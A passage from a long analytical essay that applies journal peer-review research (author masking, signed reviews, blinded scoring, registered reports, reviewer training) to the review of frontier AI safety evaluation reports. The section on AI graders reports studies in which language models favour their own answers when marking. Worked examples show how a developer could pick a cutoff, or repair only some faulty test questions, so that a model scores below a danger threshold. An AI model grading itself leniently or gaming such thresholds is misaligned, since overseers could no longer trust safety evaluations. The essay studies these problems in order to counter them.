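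For the same reason, an average over all papers can miss the effect. At the web search conference, reviewers who saw names gave about the same average score as those who didn't, even though they favoured papers from top companies. Bruce and colleagues pooled three trials of recommendations to reject and got an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.50, so masking could make reviewers either harsher or kinder. In a later analysis of 11 trials, which Parmanne and colleagues cite, reviewers recommended acceptance 14.2% of the time with masking and 19.0% without it. That suggests masked reviewers are slightly harsher overall, but the overall rates don't show which authors are worse off.

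### Whether reputation is a useful clue

The kinder verdicts may be defensible, because a researcher with a long record of good work is probably more likely to have done the next study well. A reviewer with only two hours may be right to consider that record. If so, reviewers who know the names should predict which papers turn out well better than reviewers who don't.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found that showing reviewers the authors' names changed their verdicts but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors and marked down those with Asian first authors. Their ratings predicted eventual publication about as well as ratings by reviewers who did not see names, and neither set predicted the quality of the accepted talks.

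Publication is an imperfect test, because the next journal's reviewers may be impressed by the same names. But that would tend to make the reviewers who had seen the names look better, and they still did no better than those who hadn't. The two systems in the experiment agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, which the researchers attribute partly to the unreliability of reviewing in general. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that the average score from two masked reviewers at their conference had a reliability of 0.50, and that four reviewers would have raised it to 0.63. An organiser who wants more reliable verdicts may gain more by adding reviewers than by hiding names.

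### How often masking fails

Masking often fails because reviewers work out who wrote the paper. It succeeded for 73% of reviewers in the 1990 trial and 68% in the five-journal trial, although the rate was 90% at one of the five journals. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* describes an audit of two radiology journals in which 34% of manuscripts contained information that did or could reveal the authors or their institution. Authors had left their initials in the text, referred to their own work "in press", or shown their hospital's name in a figure. At a third journal, the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, reviewers in a 2015 survey correctly identified the authors in 90.3% of cases. Reviewers identified authors far less often in the trials, so the survey figure may count only reviewers who guessed.

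Reviewers most easily recognise well-known authors, for whom masking matters most. Justice and colleagues found that the odds of masking a generally known author were 0.3 times those for other authors. If masking works for 75% of little-known authors, it would therefore work for about 47% of well-known ones. Tomkins and colleagues describe software built by Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the author had published at least 100 papers.

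Failed masking shrinks the effect a trial measures because some "masked" reviewers behave like unmasked ones. Suppose hiding the name raises the quality of a review by 0.5 points, but only when the reviewer fails to guess it. If masking succeeded 68% of the time, the trial would show an average gain of about 0.34 points. This lies within the intervals that Justice and colleagues reported, so their trial does not rule out a benefit from perfect masking. Their separate analysis of successfully masked manuscripts doesn't rule it out either, because those manuscripts mostly had lesser-known authors. Justice and colleagues suggest that they may have found no benefit because they could not hide the authors most likely to receive lenient reviews.

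Failed masking is a less convincing explanation for the results on planted errors. The orthopaedic reviewers found no more errors when the names were hidden, but they were harsher, which suggests that the masking worked well enough to affect their judgement.

### Naming the reviewers instead

Some editors have tried revealing the reviewers' names instead of hiding the authors', hoping that reviewers will take more care if their reviews are signed. But reviewers may also soften their criticism.

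In one *BMJ* trial, van Rooyen and colleagues took 125 consecutive papers and asked one of each paper's two reviewers to reveal their identity to the authors. Editors who didn't know which reviewer had agreed rated the named reviewers' reports 3.09 out of 5 on average and the anonymous ones 3.06. The 95% interval excluded any difference large enough to matter to an editor. However, 35% of the reviewers who would have to give their name declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. In the earlier trial with planted weaknesses, reviewers who signed their reports found no more of the weaknesses than those who stayed anonymous.

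In a later *BMJ* trial of 471 manuscripts, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), a random group of reviewers were warned that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. Editors rated the two groups' reviews almost equally, with a difference of 0.04 points (95% interval −0.09 to 0.17). The warned reviewers took about three hours, 25 minutes longer than the others, and were not significantly more likely to recommend acceptance.

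The pooled trial results are slightly better for signing reviews than for masking. Bruce and colleagues found that revealing reviewers' names raised the quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24), an effect that is very small but reliably above zero. Named reviewers also recommended rejection less often, with an odds ratio of 0.56 (0.33 to 0.94), though this result varied a good deal between trials. We can't tell from the trials whether named reviewers are fairer or more afraid of giving offence.

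In the 2010 *BMJ* trial, when a reviewer recommended rejection, authors rated the review 0.6 points lower than editors did, even though nobody had told the authors what the reviewer had recommended. The same thing happened in the 1999 *BMJ* trial, where editors gave favourable and unfavourable reviews almost the same marks. An AI developer's opinion of how helpful an outside reviewer has been may be biased in the same way, so it is a poor measure of the review's quality.

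### Masking a report on a frontier model

All this evidence comes from reviews of research papers, mostly in medicine. The closest parallel to AI is the computer science conference, where large technology companies had a bigger advantage than famous authors or top universities. Those companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook, and both Google and Facebook (now Meta) develop leading AI models. But the conference reviewers were deciding whether to accept a paper. A reviewer of an evaluation report has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and may distrust a large company's reassurances about that. Seeing the developer's name could make the verdict kinder or harsher, and we can't tell which from the journal trials.

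Masking a whole report would rarely work, because the model description and the developer's thresholds usually identify the company. Removing them would take out much of what the reviewer needs. Even then, a reviewer guessing at random among six developers would be right about 17% of the time, and a specialist who knows how each company writes and tests would do far better. In the journal trials, reviewers often recognised well-known authors even though there were thousands of possible ones.

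Extracts are more promising. The invented biology test from the start of this account would fit into a few lines giving the type of question, the testing conditions, the cutoff, the score and the conclusion. A reviewer could object to the lack of tools, or to drawing conclusions about laboratory work from written answers, without knowing which company ran the test. Someone outside the companies could prepare extracts from several reports in a common format, so that house style wouldn't reveal the company. Reviewers would judge the extract and write down their objections, then read the full report, with the company's name, and record whether they changed their minds and why.

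The conference experiment offers some support for this order of work, because masked reviewers mostly kept their judgements after learning who had written the papers. After the experiment, they learned the names and discussed the papers with the reviewers who had known the names from the start. The masked reviewers changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that was not statistically significant.

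Extracts contain only what the person preparing them thought worth including, so they won't help anyone notice a missing threat or a test that the developer ran and left out. They also don't help with independent testing, because a tester who works with the model will usually know whose it is. Hiding the developer's identity from a reviewer is different from hiding from a scorer which model wrote an answer. A company can do the latter internally.

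Masking may be more useful for reports by small outside evaluators. Anyone can test an open model such as DeepSeek or Qwen, so the model's name doesn't reveal who tested it. A university group or new nonprofit that reports a dangerous ability in such a model is in much the same position as the novice in the finance experiment. Officials or funders comparing its report with one from a famous organisation might be quicker to decide that its data don't support its conclusions, and might have more trouble finding people willing to review it. These officials or funders could hide the evaluator's name but keep the model's. The evaluator would have to remove references to its own earlier work and testing software, because such details gave authors away at the radiology journals.

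Anyone who hides authors' names should still tell reviewers what interest the author has in the result. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would abandon masking, partly because reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can't judge conflicts of interest. This is a serious problem in AI, where a report's author often wants to sell the model. A label such as "written by the model's developer" or "written by an evaluator whom the developer paid" would tell reviewers about the conflict without revealing a name that could sway them.

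## Blinding the scorers and fixing the rules before the results

A developer can keep some information from the people who produce and judge its evaluation results, even though it can rarely hide its name from the report's readers. In blinded scoring, the scorer doesn't know which model, condition or person produced the answer or outcome being judged. In results-blind review, reviewers approve a study's question, method and decision rule before anyone knows the results. These two methods can keep some errors out of a report, whereas masking authors can only change how someone reads the finished version.

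### Clinical trials with two sets of assessors

In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judge the same outcome, such as whether a wound has healed, but only one set knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. In these trials, an odds ratio below 1 means the new treatment led to fewer failures. The odds ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of failure by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically report a cut of about 49%.

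Unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups, but more so towards patients on the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors did among those patients, and 18% fewer in the control group.

A few judgements were enough to cause the bias. In the median trial with data on agreement, the two sets of assessors agreed on 78% of patients. Reclassifying about 3% of patients would typically have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment's effect. The biology test invented earlier was similarly sensitive. Its corrected score was 96 out of 180, so rejecting seven more answers (4% of the total) would have brought it below the 50% cutoff.

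Most of the 21 trials had subjective outcomes, and the bias probably depends on that. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial design, reports similar results for other subjective measures. For example, unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations on rating scales. But when the review pooled studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, it found no clear effect of blinding, with a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13).

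The MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard, Savović and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same topics and also found no apparent exaggeration. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out that separate trials may differ in more than blinding, and that comparisons within the same trial have found exaggerations of 27% to 36%. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, also places more confidence in comparisons within trials. These comparisons are the better guide for outcomes that need judgement, whereas blinding matters much less for counting deaths.

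### People who score AI tests

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test, but scoring a free-text answer about a failed laboratory procedure takes judgement, as assessing a healing wound does. Someone has to decide whether the advice is specific enough to use. A scorer who works for the developer may know that a high score will delay the release.

To blind the scoring, the developer could remove the names from all answers and shuffle the new model's answers together with those from an older model and from virologists. Each scorer would then mark the model and the virologists by the same standard, which matters if the cutoff depends on how well virologists do. Scorers may still recognize the model by its style, so the developer could ask them to guess the source of each answer after marking it, to learn how often the blinding failed.

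Experts who rate a model's help by working with it are harder to blind, because they know they are using an AI. The developer can still give each expert the new model for some tasks and its predecessor for others, without revealing which is which. In a study where novices do laboratory work with or without a model, the novices will know their group, but the person who inspects their work doesn't have to know it.

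We can't infer from the clinical figures how biased the scorers of AI tests are. A developer could measure this with fairly little effort by giving the same answers to two groups of scorers and telling only one group which model wrote them.

### AI graders

Many developers and researchers use language models to mark answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked the same answer. The results for five of the graders show how much the bias varied:

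| Grader | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher than others did | Difference in score for its own answers (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did, but ranked them higher because it marked its competitors' answers down even more. A dangerous-capability test usually needs a score rather than a ranking, so a developer can't assume that a model will inflate its own score just because it ranks itself too high.

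Some of the apparent bias may be good judgement. The graders as a whole ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first by a wide margin, so Opus may have ranked its own answers first because it was better at recognising good ones. The researchers had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions, which would help to separate bias from good judgement.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks with a known right answer. One was a programming benchmark, where running the code shows whether it passes each test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as a pass when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. That was the most extreme case, and the larger Gemma models showed no clear preference. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall, so high accuracy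 doesn't rule out a large bias, as in the clinical trials.

Using a different model from the same family doesn't solve the problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models, none of which judged its own answers. A family's answers still received 6.7 percentage points more support from graders in that family than from the others. The researchers' statistical analysis linked much of this preference to text from the graders' own family being more predictable to them. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

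Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies overstated how much graders favour their own answers. They took questions that a grader had answered badly and replaced its answer with another model's equally bad one. Graders often chose the substitute too, which suggests that their votes reflected uncertainty rather than self-preference. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in the repeated experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. *Play Favorites* (2025), which adjusts for answer quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers but that Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

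The size of the bias is therefore still in dispute, but uncertainty is also a problem for a safety test. A grader that couldn't answer a hard virology question may be unable to mark the new model's answer correctly, so human experts would have to check at least a sample of those marks.

Hiding names from an AI grader has limited benefit. Ansari and colleagues found that showing the names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for hiding the source. Ten models chose ingredients for a story from a fixed list, so that writing style couldn't reveal who had chosen. Without labels, the models did not favour their own choices after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two graders that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.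 But labelling a selection as the grader's own, rather than another model's, raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Removing labels is worthwhile, but it doesn't hide the style of the answer, which may be what graders mostly respond to.

Whether a lenient grader is dangerous depends on the test. Giving a model too much credit for biology makes it look more dangerous than it is, while overlooking signs that it deceived a user makes it look safer. Pombal and colleagues found that graders were especially prone to favour themselves on criteria that deduct marks for a fault, and a test for deception works similarly.

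A developer can reduce these problems by using graders from several other model families and showing paired answers in both orders. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five graders from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes.

### Registered reports

Blinded scoring doesn't stop a developer from choosing a convenient interpretation once the scores are in. Some journals deal with the same problem through registered reports, a form of results-blind review. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the steps:

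1. The authors submit their research question, any preliminary evidence and their proposed method.
2. Reviewers judge the importance of the question and the quality of the method, and can suggest changes.
3. The journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the authors follow the agreed design.
4. The authors carry out the study and write it up.
5. Reviewers check whether the authors did what they had proposed and interpreted the results responsibly.

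This is stricter than preregistration, in which authors record a plan in advance but nobody has to approve it.

*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The researchers think this is plausibly because registered reports leave less room for suppressing unwelcome results or reanalysing data until a positive result appears. AI developers usually want a score below the threshold.

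The Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, also describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers were either by the same lead authors or on similar topics in the same journals. The reviewers judged the methods before reading the results. Registered reports got better average ratings on all 19 criteria, with substantial differences for the rigour of the method and analysis but slight ones for novelty.

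Neither comparison assigned studies to a format at random. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect. Comparing papers by the same lead author helps to rule out differences between careful and careless researchers, but a researcher may still choose the format for their best-planned project. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial of the format. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still found relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended.

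### Choosing the cutoff before or after the score

Someone has to turn the wording of a capability threshold into a number. Suppose the developer in the biology example tests its next model on a new set of 180 questions without having chosen a cutoff. The model gets 101 right, or 56.1%. Staff can now defend any of three rules:

| Rule for treating the model as above the threshold | Result at 56.1% |
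|---|---|
| It scores at least 50%, as in the previous test | Above |
| It scores at least 60%, the virologists' average | Below |
| The whole 95% interval (48.9% to 63.4%) lies above 50% | Below |

Staff choose the second rule and write that the model "performs below the level of working virologists". That is true, and the rule sounds sensible, but readers cannot tell from the report that staff considered a rule that would have required stronger safeguards. If staff can always pick the most convenient of the three rules, the real cutoff is 60%, even if the report implies a different one.

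Now suppose the developer sends its plan to an outside reviewer before running the test. The plan gives the questions, the marking guide, the tools the model may use and a cutoff of 50%. The reviewer can object that the cutoff is too high, because a novice may need less help than a virologist could give. At that point the reviewer doesn't know whether a lower cutoff would affect this model. The model then scores 56.1%, above the agreed cutoff. The developer can still argue that the model is safe, but it has to argue openly against its own rule, because the reviewer has a dated copy of the plan.

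For this to work, the developer must submit the plan before testing any version of the model on those questions. Otherwise staff could see an early version score 56% and then propose a cutoff of 60%. The reviewer would also need a record of every run, in case the developer repeats the test and reports only the lowest score.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will settle the matter, which makes it hard to set a single cutoff. A company in that position could still record which tests it will run, what result would worry it, and what further evidence would change its mind.

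### When the test itself is wrong

Developers often discover faults in a test after they see the results. The score on the first version of the biology test was 42%, and three corrections raised it to 53.3%. If the developer had promised not to change anything, it would have had to keep the wrong score and the wrong decision.

But allowing repairs brings back some of the freedom that the plan was meant to remove. Suppose 24 of the 180 new questions give away the answer in their wording, and the model got all of them right. Another 24 have a wrong answer in the marking guide, and the model got no credit for any of them. Staff who are disappointed by the score of 56.1% look only for faults that raised it, so they find only the first group. Removing those questions gives 77 out of 156, or 49.4%, which is just below the cutoff. Removing both groups gives 77 out of 132, or 58.3%. Removing the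 first group was correct, but removing only that group led to the wrong decision.

Blinding helps here too, because someone who hasn't seen the score or the model's answers can check all 180 questions and decide which to remove. The developer should keep the original cutoff, publish the score before and after the repair, and explain the changes. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* similarly leaves authors free to report findings they did not plan.

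Developers could also make a repair immediately if it raises the score, but ask the outside reviewer to approve any repair that brings the score below the cutoff. This would produce some false alarms, and the review would take time when the developer may have only days left before a release. The developer and the reviewer would need to agree beforehand on who decides if they can't settle a dispute in time, and whether to delay the release.

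## Can reviewers be trained to find more errors?

Unlike masking, training still works when everyone knows which company wrote a report. The fullest summary of the evidence from journals is *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by Hesselberg and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They searched for randomised trials up to April 2022 and found ten, eight of journal reviewers and two of grant reviewers. Some reviewers attended workshops or had mentors, while others received videos, written guides, checklists or written feedback.

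| Comparison | Outcome | Difference (95% interval) | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists, or usual practice | Share of checklist items adequately reported (0 to 1) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 2 trials, 421 manuscripts | Moderate |
| Training or usual practice | Seeded errors found, out of nine | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.90) | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | Low |
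| Training or usual practice | Rated quality of reviews | 0.13 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.33) | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | Low |
| Training or usual practice | Change in rated quality | −0.15 standard deviations (−0.39 to 0.10) | 5 trials, 258 reviewers | Low |
| Video course or none | Agreement between grant reviewers | 0.14 points (−0.07 to 0.35) | 1 trial, 75 reviewers | Very low |
| Structured feedback on scoring or general information | Change in agreement between grant reviewers | 0.18 points (−0.14 to 0.50) | 1 trial, 41 reviewers | Low |

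Hesselberg and colleagues conclude that training may bring little or no improvement, but they have little confidence in most of the evidence. Most of the trials were small and left out important information about their methods, and it was unclear whether they measured the quality of reviews validly.

The number of errors found is the only outcome in the table whose interval excludes zero. It is also the closest to what a reviewer of a safety report needs to do. Agreement between reviewers is less relevant, because two people can agree on a score and both be wrong. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015), which describes the video trial, was more positive than Cochrane and reported that the video made scores more consistent and more accurate. But the video taught professors to use a rating scale properly, and a reviewer can do that without noticing more faults.

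### A day's training at the *BMJ*

The error count comes from a trial by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They randomly divided about 600 *BMJ* reviewers into three groups. The first attended a full day of training on what the journal's editors want from a review and how to critically appraise a randomised trial, and received written instructions and a CD-ROM to use at home. The second received a self-teaching package by post, based on the same material. The third had no training.

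The researchers chose three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, because reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. All the reviewers assessed the first paper before any training. They received the second two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. Two researchers who didn't know which group a reviewer belonged to counted the errors each review mentioned.

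On the first paper, the three groups did about equally well, and the average reviewer caught 2.58 of the nine major errors. The later averages were:

| | No training | Full-day workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers who used the package found 1.00 more major errors than the untrained group (95% interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who attended the workshop found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). Training raised the share of major errors found from about 24% to about a third.

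By the third paper, the differences had shrunk to 0.66 and 0.47 errors and were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for reviewers' earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent, but that may be too pessimistic. Cochrane's averages of 3.25 errors for trained reviewers and 2.7 for untrained ones appear to come from this same paper, with the two trained groups combined, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero.

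The trained reviewers also may not have forgotten what they learned. They found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap between the groups narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find.

Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the untrained group. On the third, 91% of the self-taught group and 74% of the untrained group did so. Rejection was the right advice for papers with nine major errors. But the researchers sent out no sound papers, so we don't know whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or only made them harsher. The difference matters for AI reports because a developer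 learns little from a reviewer who objects to every report.

An organiser could also spend the money on a second reviewer. If each untrained reviewer had a 24% chance of noticing any given error, and their chances were independent, two would find about 42% of the errors, compared with the 35% that a single self-taught reviewer found. In practice, the second reviewer would add less than this, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

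### The errors that reviewers noticed

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the same trial further in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. In all three papers, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how participants were assigned to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

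Courses on medical trials teach people to look for standard faults such as biased randomisation. Reviewers of AI evaluations could learn to look for weak elicitation in much the same way. Mistakes about context are harder to check for routinely. The closest equivalent in an evaluation report may be an error outside the test itself, such as a missing threat or a cutoff that doesn't correspond to real harm.

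Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they wrote down. One participant in a *BMJ* study later said that she saw so many errors in the paper that she described only three. A former editor of the journal replied in Times Higher Education that she had no evidence that other reviewers did the same. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough reasons to reject a paper. However, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Incomplete reporting is therefore unlikely to account for most of the missed errors.

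### Written feedback, workshops and mentors

Most of the other journal trials took place at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors routinely rate reviews from 1 to 5. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two of them. In both, the comparison group received the other reviewers' comments and the editor's decision letter, but no feedback on the quality of their own reviews.

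In the first trial, reviewers with poor or middling ratings received brief feedback. Their average rating fell by 0.13 points, while the comparison group's rose by 0.16. In the second, editors gave longer and more supportive feedback to a group that also included better reviewers. Ratings rose by 0.06 points with feedback and 0.12 without it. Neither trial showed any sign of a benefit, but only 35 reviewers in the first and 95 in the second provided enough data to analyse, so the researchers could have missed a small one.

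The journal also tested a four-hour interactive workshop, for which participants reviewed a sample manuscript in advance (Callaham and Schriger, 2002, *Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers*). *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) reports that attendees liked the journal's workshops but did not write better reviews afterwards. Participants' opinions of a course were also a poor guide to its effect at the *BMJ*, where about four fifths expected their reviews to improve.

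Houry and colleagues thought that training might work better if it dealt with the manuscript the reviewer was working on. Over four years, they randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either the usual written materials or the same materials plus a mentor for their first three reviews. The mentors were volunteers from roughly the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. Each mentor reviewed the same manuscript as the new reviewer, and the two were supposed to discuss it by email or telephone.

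The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5 for those three reviews, and the 22 others averaged 3.4. Ratings declined somewhat over time in both groups. The interval for the 0.1-point difference ran from −0.4 to 0.6, so the trial doesn't rule out an improvement of 0.4 points, the smallest that the *BMJ* researchers thought would matter to an editor. The mentoring was also light, with newcomers contacting their mentors an average of 2.6 times over three reviews, and nobody checked what they discussed.

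### Longer programmes since 2022

The Cochrane review appears to include the most recent randomised trials of reviewer training. Newer studies mostly compare the same people before and after a course.

The most thorough study, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026), examined a course in Berlin for doctoral students in health research. Over about 18 weeks, students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of small-group workshops. Before each workshop they read a manuscript that the *BMJ* was considering, then worked with an experienced mentor to write a joint review for the journal.

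Each student also reviewed one manuscript alone before the course and another afterwards. Two *BMJ* editors rated each review without knowing when the student had written it. For the 78 students who finished, the average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Forty-six students improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse. The average gain of 0.36 is larger than the *BMJ* trial's, and Rohmann and colleagues consider it meaningful to editors.

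The course had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the students' other work during those months. Rohmann and colleagues think this unlikely, because students who were older or had reviewed more papers did not start out noticeably better. The researchers did not plant errors in the manuscripts or retest the students later, so we don't know whether the students found more faults or wrote better-organised reviews, or how long the improvement lasted.

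Results from a mentoring programme for emergency medicine education fellows suggest that reviews may be better while a mentor is helping, but that the effect mostly doesn't last. *Impact of a Mentored Peer-Review Program on the Sponsoring Journal* reports that in 2023 and 2024 combined, mentored reviews made up 48% of all reviews for the journal's special issue on education, but 67% of those rated "gold standard". Past participants wrote 26% of the reviews but only 15% of the gold-standard ones. This is weak evidence, because only 39 reviews reached that standard in the two years and nobody assigned reviewers at random.

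In 2020, the organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, recruited and trained a group of new reviewers. The newcomers' reviews received higher ratings than those of the conference's usual reviewers (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*). The organisers selected the newcomers as well as training them, so the training may not explain the difference.

### Too little training

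A one-day course is short compared with the years people spend learning to do research. Schroter and colleagues suggest that journals could try training that is longer than a one-day workshop but shorter than a year of postgraduate study. They also cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews.

The link between reviewers' training and the quality of their reviews is disputed. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the training and experience of 306 reviewers with the ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Houry and colleagues cite such research to argue that academic rank, formal research training and grant funding do not predict who will review well.

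The amount of training also made little difference within the *BMJ* trial. Reviewers who spent a day with editors did no better than those who worked through the package at home. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people who neglected the package may have been more likely to drop out. Still, if time with editors mattered most, the workshop group should have done better.

How people practise may matter more than how many hours they spend. Houry and colleagues argue that to learn to analyse and write well, people need prompt, detailed feedback and a chance to try again quickly. Journals give reviewers little feedback, and it usually comes long after they have finished thinking about the paper. Peerspectives gave its students four closely supervised attempts within a few months, which may be why their ratings improved. The study had no control group, though, so it can't separate the effect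 of the method from that of the extra hours.

### Ratings that miss improvement

If editors' ratings don't reflect how many errors a reviewer finds, most of these trials could have missed a real benefit. The *BMJ* results give some support to this. On the second paper, trained reviewers found 39% to 47% more major errors than untrained ones, but their ratings were only 0.16 to 0.29 points higher, so the training would have looked almost worthless from ratings alone. The two researchers who counted errors also agreed with each other much more closely (an agreement coefficient of 0.91, where 1 is perfect) than the editors who rated quality did (0.65).

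*Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019) examined 24 scales and checklists for rating reviews and found that none defined quality. Of the 18 with more than one question, 11 had a question about whether the reviewer's comments were detailed or thorough, and only one had a question about whether the reviewer had commented on the statistical methods. A trained reviewer who catches a statistical error may therefore get little credit for it.

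Raters also score reviews higher for being longer. Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews from the NeurIPS 2022 conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the summary, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, taking care to add nothing useful. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of a review. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They also scored higher for how well they supported their judgements.

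This experiment shows that ratings can rise when a review has not improved, but leaves open whether they also miss real improvements. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which editors' ratings rose somewhat with the number of known flaws a reviewer had reported, so the ratings carry some information. In the five trials that Cochrane pooled, the change in ratings was slightly worse with training, and the top of the interval was a gain of only 0.10 standard deviations. Poor rating scales could have hidden a moderate benefit from training, but are less likely to have hidden a large one.

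The scales also have no bearing on the error counts. After training, *BMJ* reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

### Too little time or knowledge of the field

In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109, according to Bruce and colleagues. A reviewer who learns to check ten more things but has only eight more minutes will have to skip most of them or check each one less carefully.

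Spending a little more time doesn't seem to be enough to improve reviews. In the *BMJ* trial where some reviewers knew that their signed reports might appear online, those reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer but received nearly the same ratings as the others. A much better test would randomly give some reviewers a day and others a week, but none of these trials did that.

The evidence on whether knowing the field helps is equally indirect. After the Peerspectives course, 6% of the students received the top rating from the editor handling the manuscript, compared with 30% of the *BMJ*'s own reviewers. The organisers had not matched the students to manuscripts on topics they knew, whereas the journal invites reviewers it thinks are suitable. But the journal's reviewers also had more experience, and many had probably reviewed well for it before.

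The *BMJ* training trial can't settle this question, because the researchers deliberately chose papers that required little specialist knowledge. Reviewers still missed most of the errors, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't be the only reason they miss them. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that researchers may start reviewing too late in their careers to learn it, and argues for earlier training and specialised reviewers.

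The trials give some direct support to short training and poor rating scales as explanations for training's limited effect. The data on time and specialist knowledge are suggestive at best, but a two-hour limit would make it hard for any course to produce a large effect.

### Reviewers with weeks to spend

Reviewers of AI evaluation reports are few, are often paid, and can spend weeks on a single report. The review of DeepMind's safety case took nearly 80 working days, spread over three months. Such reviewers would have time to make ten more checks if a course taught them how.

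Reviewers of AI safety evaluation reports could also be trained for much longer than journal reviewers. An organisation with a dozen paid reviewers could give each of them a month of supervised practice, which *Annals of Emergency Medicine* could not have done for its roughly 1,000 registered reviewers, most of them unpaid. Schroter and colleagues also point out that journal courses have to cover many kinds of study, whereas a course on evaluation reports could concentrate on a few types of test and the ways they typically go wrong.

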